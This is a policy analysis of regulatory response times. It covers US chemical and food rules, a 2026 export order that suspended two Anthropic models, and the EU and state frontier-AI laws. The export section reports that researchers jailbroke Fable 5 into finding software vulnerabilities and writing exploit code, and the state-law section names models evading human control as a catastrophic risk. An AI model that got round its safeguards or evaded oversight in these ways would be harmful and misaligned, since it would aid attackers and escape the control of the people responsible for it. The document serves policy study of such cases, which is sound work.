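In the autumn of 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided two cases about rules the EPA had made under the reformed act. On 15 September it struck down the 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The rule had been in effect for just over two years and had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, explains that the court required a separate finding of unreasonable risk for each use, but the EPA had made only one, for the whole chemical. The judges also found too little evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment.

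Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test but kept the requirement of substantial evidence, which the court again treated as stricter than the ordinary test (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). The change of administration may also have hurt the rule's chances, since the judges asked about policies the EPA had chosen not to defend (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*). The agency may be able to rebuild part of the rule, because in 2020 it had examined the uses one by one and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

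Assessing 53 uses separately is a lot of work but possible. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, so an AI law with the same wording could leave the regulator with an endless task. Congress could avoid this by stating that the regulator may judge a model as a whole.

The second case was about asbestos. In March 2024 the EPA had banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, which Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Two Years After the EPA Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026) identifies as the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. The rule took effect that May, but some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to comply. In June 2025 the EPA asked the court to pause the lawsuits while it reconsidered parts of the rule (Bursick and Hansen, *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). A year later its lawyers were defending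 the ban (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026).

Industry groups argued that the ban went too far, while a union and health campaigners wanted it to go further. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the court could not hear the case because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed its members. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. But the judges never considered whether the ban was lawful, and if they had, they might well have struck it down after the methylene chloride ruling.

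### The Delaney Clause

The food law of 1958 left officials much less to decide. Its Delaney Clause provides that no additive is safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Because the clause does not list specific chemicals, it also covers additives invented after 1958. But it does not let the FDA consider the dose, the size of the risk or the additive's benefits. Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

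In the 1950s chemists generally measured traces in food in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion, and scientists had tested many more substances on animals at high doses. In practice, a ban on any amount of a carcinogen applied to any amount that a laboratory could detect, so it covered smaller and smaller traces as detection improved. The FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks when it approved two cosmetic dyes, one of which had an estimated lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that the clause for colourings allowed no such exception.

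The clause's fixed rule had already proved unpopular when it led to a quick but poor decision on saccharin. In March 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin, the FDA announced that it would ban the sweetener from food. Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener then on the US market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. That November Congress blocked the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead. It repeatedly extended the delay, and dropped the label in 2000 after scientists concluded that the rats' tumours came from a process that does not apply to people.

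The clause also applied to pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, so it could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more harmful one. The EPA tried to ignore negligible risks here too, until an appeals court stopped it in 1992. Faced with the loss of dozens of pesticides, Congress voted unanimously in August 1996 to remove pesticide residues from the clause. The new test for both raw and processed food is a "reasonable certainty" of no harm from a person's total exposure.

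An AI law could become outdated in the same way. Suppose it banned any model found to give any help to someone making a biological weapon. As tests improved, they would detect slight help from more and more models, including some that offered almost nothing beyond what a textbook does. A ban on "substantial" help would avoid this problem but lead to arguments about what "substantial" means.

### Red No. 3

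Even the Delaney Clause has no effect until a regulator applies it. In January 1990 the FDA banned Red No. 3, a synthetic dye, from cosmetics and skin medicines because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The FDA could end the dye's approval for those uses easily because it was only provisional. The approval for food was permanent, so withdrawing it required a separate procedure. The agency said it planned to do this, but it allowed the dye in sweets and cakes for another 35 years.

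Consumer and health groups petitioned the FDA in 2022. California banned the dye from food in October 2023, effective January 2027. The FDA revoked approval of the dye in January 2025 and gave food companies until 15 January 2027 to stop using it. The FDA said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in humans, but that the clause left it no choice. The delay therefore probably did little harm, but it would have been just as long for a dye that was dangerous to people, unless somebody had pressed the agency to act.

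### Why the same vague words had different effects

| Hazard | First public evidence | Safeguard in force | Response time | Lasting response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | Known before the 1976 act, so timed from October 1976 | August 1990, for some products; May 2024, for the remaining uses | Almost 14 years; about 47½ years for the remaining uses | 50 years, when the lawsuits against the 2024 ban failed in November 2026 |
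| PCBs | 1966 | January 1979 | 12 years | 12 years |
| Saccharin | March 1977 | February 1978, warning label | 11 months | 11 months; label dropped in 2000 |
| Red No. 3 in food | January 1990 at the latest | January 2027 | 37 years | Not yet tested |

The EPA applies both the 1996 pesticide test and the "unreasonable risk" test, which are about equally vague, but the results were very different. Congress gave the agency ten years to reassess 9,721 limits on pesticide residues. By the deadline in August 2006, it had finished 9,637 and recommended revoking about 3,200 of them. The main reason for the difference was probably that a pesticide company, like a medicine company, must supply the evidence that its product is safe, whereas the EPA had to build the case against asbestos itself. Pesticide companies also paid fees towards the work, and more than half of the decisions left a limit unchanged,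 so the comparison makes the pesticide programme look somewhat better than it was.

The standard of review mattered too, and it can also lead courts to rule against an agency that does too little. In May 2026, the court in *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (Gould, 2026) sent a rule on a flame retardant back to the EPA. According to Beveridge & Diamond's summary, the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated. The court left the existing rule in force while the EPA reconsidered it, so people kept its protection. An AI law could require courts to do the same, unless a challenger showed that the safeguard itself was dangerous.

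The effect of a missed deadline depends on whether people are exposed to the chemical in the meantime. Since 2016, a company has needed a decision from the EPA before it can make a new chemical. GAO found that the agency typically met the 90-day limit for these reviews less than 10% of the time, but the chemicals stayed off the market while it worked. When the EPA is late with an existing chemical, people remain exposed to it. Requiring approval before release would only partly work for AI models, because a developer may find a new danger in a model that millions of people already use. For that case, Congress could make a temporary restriction take effect automatically if the regulator missed its deadline, and let the developer ask a court to lift it.

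## The 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government had to respond to a suspected danger in an AI model already in use. Congress had passed no law on recalling AI models, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports. On 12 June it sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and that evening the company switched off its two newest models for all users worldwide. Officials had never used export law this way, and they reversed the decision 18 days later.

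### Three days on the market

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use (S&P Global, 2026). The review was not ready in June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks.

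Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. At the launch, Anthropic warned that probably no model could be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards.

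Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, published in the newsletter Keeping Pace News, says Amazon told senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June.

Officials telephoned Anthropic the next day. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

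Lutnick prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute that evening and lost access at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

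On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes his letter. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

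### How a letter became a binding order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department wide power over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses this power by publishing regulations that list controlled items and destinations. Lutnick instead combined several provisions, which was faster.

He first cited a section of the act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that this regulation lets the bureau require a licence for a specific export. The bureau can do so only if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries,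 including China and Russia.

The bureau imposes such a requirement by sending the company a private "is informed" letter, which binds it immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a wider rule. The department had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

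The ban applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil counts as an export to that person's home country.

None of this required a public proposal or comments. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review, which leaves a company with fewer grounds to sue. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not explain why they feared this.

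Other departments did not formally review the order either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already questioned the process in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the act as requiring before any control on an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence the department had and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

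### Whether using a model counts as an export

Users of Fable 5 exchange text with the model over the internet, while its weights stay on the provider's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered what the government might be trying to control. Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any of its customers. The government could also argue that certain answers are controlled technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not stop them, which Anthropic disputed.

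The bureau's earlier statements also counted against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied on these opinions for years and that all three were still on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a "release" if it does not reveal the technology.

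Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Source code can sometimes be reconstructed this way, yet the deemed export rule does not cover the running version. The comparison favours Anthropic, although it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reconstructing source code.

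In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled US technology. The bill was still pending in June. A court might infer from it that the bureau did not yet have this power. The Supreme Court drew similar inferences from Congress's behaviour when it ruled against the FDA on cigarettes and the EPA on power plants. However, legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law.

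The military-intelligence regulation was also a poor fit. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported the fear that foreign intelligence services would want these models. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it equally to citizens of Canada and Britain. The government might have defended a ban on sending the weights to China fairly easily, but it would have had much more trouble defending one that covered ordinary customers in friendly countries. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would have decided for themselves what the statute meant, though how far the major questions doctrine applies to national security is unsettled.

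Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the US government in Washington over the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. It also compared the models to books and other "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

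The order stayed in effect for a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned. In *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says the case was about whether an agency can cut off "commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question.

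### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless. Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos through Fable 5.

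Anthropic, by contrast, called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour and not the model's abilities in general, and said that nobody had yet found a universal one. After two weeks of working on the evidence with Amazon and the government, it reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

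If those tests are right, the order took almost nothing away from potential attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but the details are specific enough for others to check. The government gave no comparable public account of the danger. A cybersecurity executive quoted in Frazier's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) also thought this kind of information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter in which security researchers asked the government to reconsider.

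Kessler later denied that the decision rested on a warning from Amazon's chief executive. He told the House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That finding is difficult to reconcile with an emergency, unless officials knew something they could not disclose.

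The two sides also disagreed about the phone calls. The senior official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and unavailable. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A written notice of the problem with a deadline to respond, even within a few hours, would have left a record showing who was right.

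Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. The order therefore led to a safeguard that remained after the order ended, though Anthropic says it would have treated the behaviour as a borderline case.

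### Was the order political?

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the export order arrived. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. After the export order, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other developers' models with comparable cyber abilities.

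NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that in August federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin called the government's record justifying its measures against Anthropic "slim". The government was expected to contest the ruling.

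Her decision did not concern the export order, which came from a different department. There is also evidence against a political motive. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested in Anthropic and would have lost from a campaign to ruin it. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI to delay its next model too. OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of partners, so officials did not need to issue an order. Officials also lifted the restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks, which they might not have done if they had mainly wanted to punish it.

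The evidence is inconclusive, but it shows why an agency with such a power should have to publish its reasons and test competing models in the same way. Otherwise, even a justified order against a company the president dislikes will look like revenge, and other developers may conclude that good relations with the White House matter more than good safeguards.

### A very fast order

| Date | Export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
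|---|---|
| First public evidence | 12 June 2026, although officials heard of the jailbreak the evening before |
| Claim of power | 12 June, in Lutnick's letter |
| Binding act | 12 June |
| Entry into force | 12 June, with both models off by midnight |
| Fate | Eased on 26 June and withdrawn on 30 June, with no court ruling |

The response time was about a day, even when measured from Amazon's private warning. By comparison, OSHA took 57 days to publish its emergency vaccination standard after the president announced it, and the DEA must give 30 days' notice before it temporarily bans a drug. The order has no lasting response time because it ended before a court or Congress confirmed it.

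The delay can also reasonably be measured from as early as late April. The broader hazard was a model that could find and exploit flaws in important software, and Anthropic says that by the end of June it had been working with officials on their approach to such models for about ten weeks. By this measure, the delay was about seven weeks. That is still much shorter than most responses by US agencies, but it was long enough to write down some criteria for withdrawing a model.

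The letter worked so quickly because it had to reach only one company, which ran its models on servers it controlled. The same order would have done little against published weights because, as Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), nobody can practically contain their spread. The department also could not switch off Kimi K2.7 by writing to an American developer.

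The order also worked quickly partly because Anthropic chose to obey at once. Anthropic could have asked a court that weekend to suspend the order, and it would have had a serious argument because it is unclear whether access counts as an export. A less cautious company, or one facing a permanent ban, might well have gone to court.

### An order that was too broad

Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, but his order cut off nearly everyone's access to the models. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, whom the export rules did not mention. Organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems also lost it. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein adds that a ban covering foreign employees could have excluded some researchers needed to fix the problem.

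The case for including Mythos 5 in the order was especially weak. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the organisations using Mythos already had permission to use its full abilities. The department implicitly accepted this two weeks later, when it restored approved organisations' access to Mythos before lifting any restriction on Fable.

The order was this broad partly because it was issued under export-control law. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, such as by serial number. An export order restricts access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check and which is a poor guide to who will launch a cyberattack. A power designed for AI could have let the department restrict the dangerous function, or require a new classifier within days, while people kept using the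 rest of the model.

A broad order can still be sensible when officials do not yet know how serious a danger is. If Fable 5 had given anyone the full abilities of Mythos, losing access to it for 18 days would have been a minor loss by comparison. But such a precaution needs an expiry date and a way to end it early. The letter of 12 June set out no tests that Anthropic could pass to get its models back, so the company had to negotiate with officials. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved their concerns.

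Other developers learned even less. Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that the order violated basic principles of the rule of law. He wrote that people should know in advance which rules apply to them, that officials should act only with clear authority, and that the government should treat similar models alike. His colleague Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, went further and called the arrangement possibly worse than an "FDA for AI", which Cato also opposes. The FDA at least follows a process that Congress set up, gives technical reasons and allows appeals.

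The demand for advance notice can't be fully met, because nobody can publish a rule about a hazard that nobody has foreseen. But Congress can set out in advance who may use an emergency power, what they must find before using it, and how a company can respond. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism.

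The Commerce Department could have given more guidance without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that it could have put models with certain abilities into a temporary category on its public control list. Just Security argues that it could at least have published the threat, the remedy and the likelihood of action against similar models. It also warns that an administration unwilling to regulate AI safety more generally may have no tool except private orders to individual companies.

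Even a willing regulator would have lacked an accepted way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different attacks it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. Companies should not set such a scale alone, but a regulator could use one to decide within hours whether to warn a developer or shut down a model.

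### What followed

News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no similar letter to another AI developer, but such letters are private, so one could exist. The threat of another letter also affects companies. Kessler told the House committee that they now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the process in the June executive order. The president had described that process as voluntary. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

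Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The bureau did publish an interim final rule on remote access in November, but it concerned chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to firms based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November.

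The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) called this "a logical extension of existing controls". The licence applies to the physical chips, so the bureau did not have to argue that using a computer over the internet is an export. The same rule repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The repeal also removed the control list's entry for AI model weights. Five months after the order against Anthropic, the bureau had removed the part of its regulations that dealt most directly with AI models and had not said whether a foreigner who types a question into one is receiving an export.

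## The EU AI Act and the state laws on frontier AI

The European Union and California had laws on dangerous AI models before the June 2026 export order, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws set out many of their details in the text itself, including lists of uses, a threshold number of computing operations, named kinds of harm, and deadlines in days or hours. They differ most in how much officials can change without new legislation.

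### From a list of uses to general-purpose models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these were safety components of products such as medical devices. The rest appeared in an annex listing uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. A developer had to decide what its system was for and, if that use was on the list, test and document the system before selling it.

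A large language model has no single purpose. Under the proposal, a company that built a hiring tool on one would have had to vouch for the data and accuracy of a model it had bought and could not inspect, while the model's developer might have had no duties. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, so the Commission could have seen this problem when it wrote the list.

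The Council of member states began adding rules for general-purpose systems to the draft Act before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The position it adopted six days later left the Commission to work out how the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed in December on a new chapter with two levels of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

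| Date | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the new chapter |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The EU's response time is 32 months if measured from the release of ChatGPT, or 44 months if it runs until the Commission could punish a violation. It is more than five years if measured from the release of GPT-3.

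The new chapter is closer to a broad mandate than the rest of the act. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the act does not limit to a list. These can include any serious effect on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely. When the list of uses failed, European legislators mostly replaced it with a general standard, and used a numerical threshold to decide which models it covers.

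The requirements for the uses on the original list have also been slow to take effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. It could not move the dates by itself because they were in the statute. In 2026 legislators agreed to wait until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even the uses that the Commission foresaw in 2021 will have gone more than six and a half years without these requirements.

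### What the Commission can change without a new law

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. But adding a ninth area would take a new law. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three.

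The Commission can use the same procedure to raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations. It can also add to the benchmarks and indicators used to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities.

The Commission can act more quickly by designating a single model as posing systemic risk. This power makes the EU threshold much less rigid than it looks. The Commission can use it on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and neither Parliament nor the Council gets a period to object. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

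The code of practice supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with developers, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also explains how to identify others. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is the easiest part of the system to update because revising it does not require a vote in Parliament.

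By the end of 2025, the code was the only one of these tools in use. The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold, added a use to the high-risk list or announced that it had designated a model below the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a general-purpose model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. US officials had no comparable power over Fable 5. Unlike the export order, which depended on who was using the model, the European power depends on what a model might do. The Commission must still give the company a chance to respond.

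### Three state laws based on disclosure

California's SB 53 succeeded the vetoed SB 1047. It was proposed on 7 January 2025 and enacted that September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's launch.

The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic information about the model, and they must also report serious incidents.

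SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company can therefore change its own framework the day it learns of a new hazard, which is faster than any agency could revise a rule. But it can weaken its framework just as fast, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

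The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of mass harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's text closely and contains no such ban. A later Senate bill would partly reverse that change by requiring regulators to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028.

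Illinois followed with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it is the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the audits and the duty to publish a framework until January 2028. Auditors must have access to unredacted documents, but they check whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe enough.

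All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. These categories are fairly wide, but the definition would miss a thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each, because none reaches the minimum. It would also miss a model that persuaded many people to harm themselves, unless the model had escaped control or committed something like a crime. The EU's definition of systemic risk could cover both cases.

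None of the three state laws lets an official order a dangerous model off the market. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for violations, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Smaller developers in those two states must also report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

### Who can change the definitions

An earlier version of California's law would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed this power to meet objections from opponents. They also dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue minimum from $100 million to $500 million. Instead of the attorney general updating the definition, the state's Department of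 Technology must recommend changes to the main definitions each year from January 2027, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

New York gave its regulator more freedom. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the law, and it "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office cannot change the 10^26 threshold or the list of catastrophic risks. A company could also argue that the power to "consider" requirements does not include the power to impose them. The office would probably win, because the section is headed "rulemaking authority", but a court case could delay it.

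| Law | Who can change the definition of a covered model | Direction | Procedure | Coverage of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Either | Delegated act, or designation of one model | Uncertain before release |
| SB 53 (California) | The legislature | Either | New statute, after yearly recommendations from January 2027 | Framework and confidential summaries |
| RAISE (New York) | The legislature; the regulator can add reporting duties | Either; more reporting | New statute; rulemaking for reporting | Framework and confidential summaries |
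| SB 315 (Illinois) | The legislature | Either | New statute, after yearly recommendations from January 2029 | Confidential summaries; framework from 2028 |

The first Illinois recommendations are due 30 months after the governor signed the law. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons would double about eight times in that period. New York's regulator must start publishing recommendations a year earlier.

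The state laws are clearer than the EU's about internal use, which can begin months before a model's release. In all three states, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose a different schedule and notify the state, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. The summaries are confidential. Because the laws require a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes, a developer that does few assessments will have little to report.

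The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to its explanatory text, the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the act covers a model that its developer has not yet released.

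### How a compute threshold ages

A threshold based on training computation can go out of date in two ways. First, as computers get cheaper, more models exceed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be ordinary models by then. Second, better methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less computation, so some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would solve the first problem but make the second worse.

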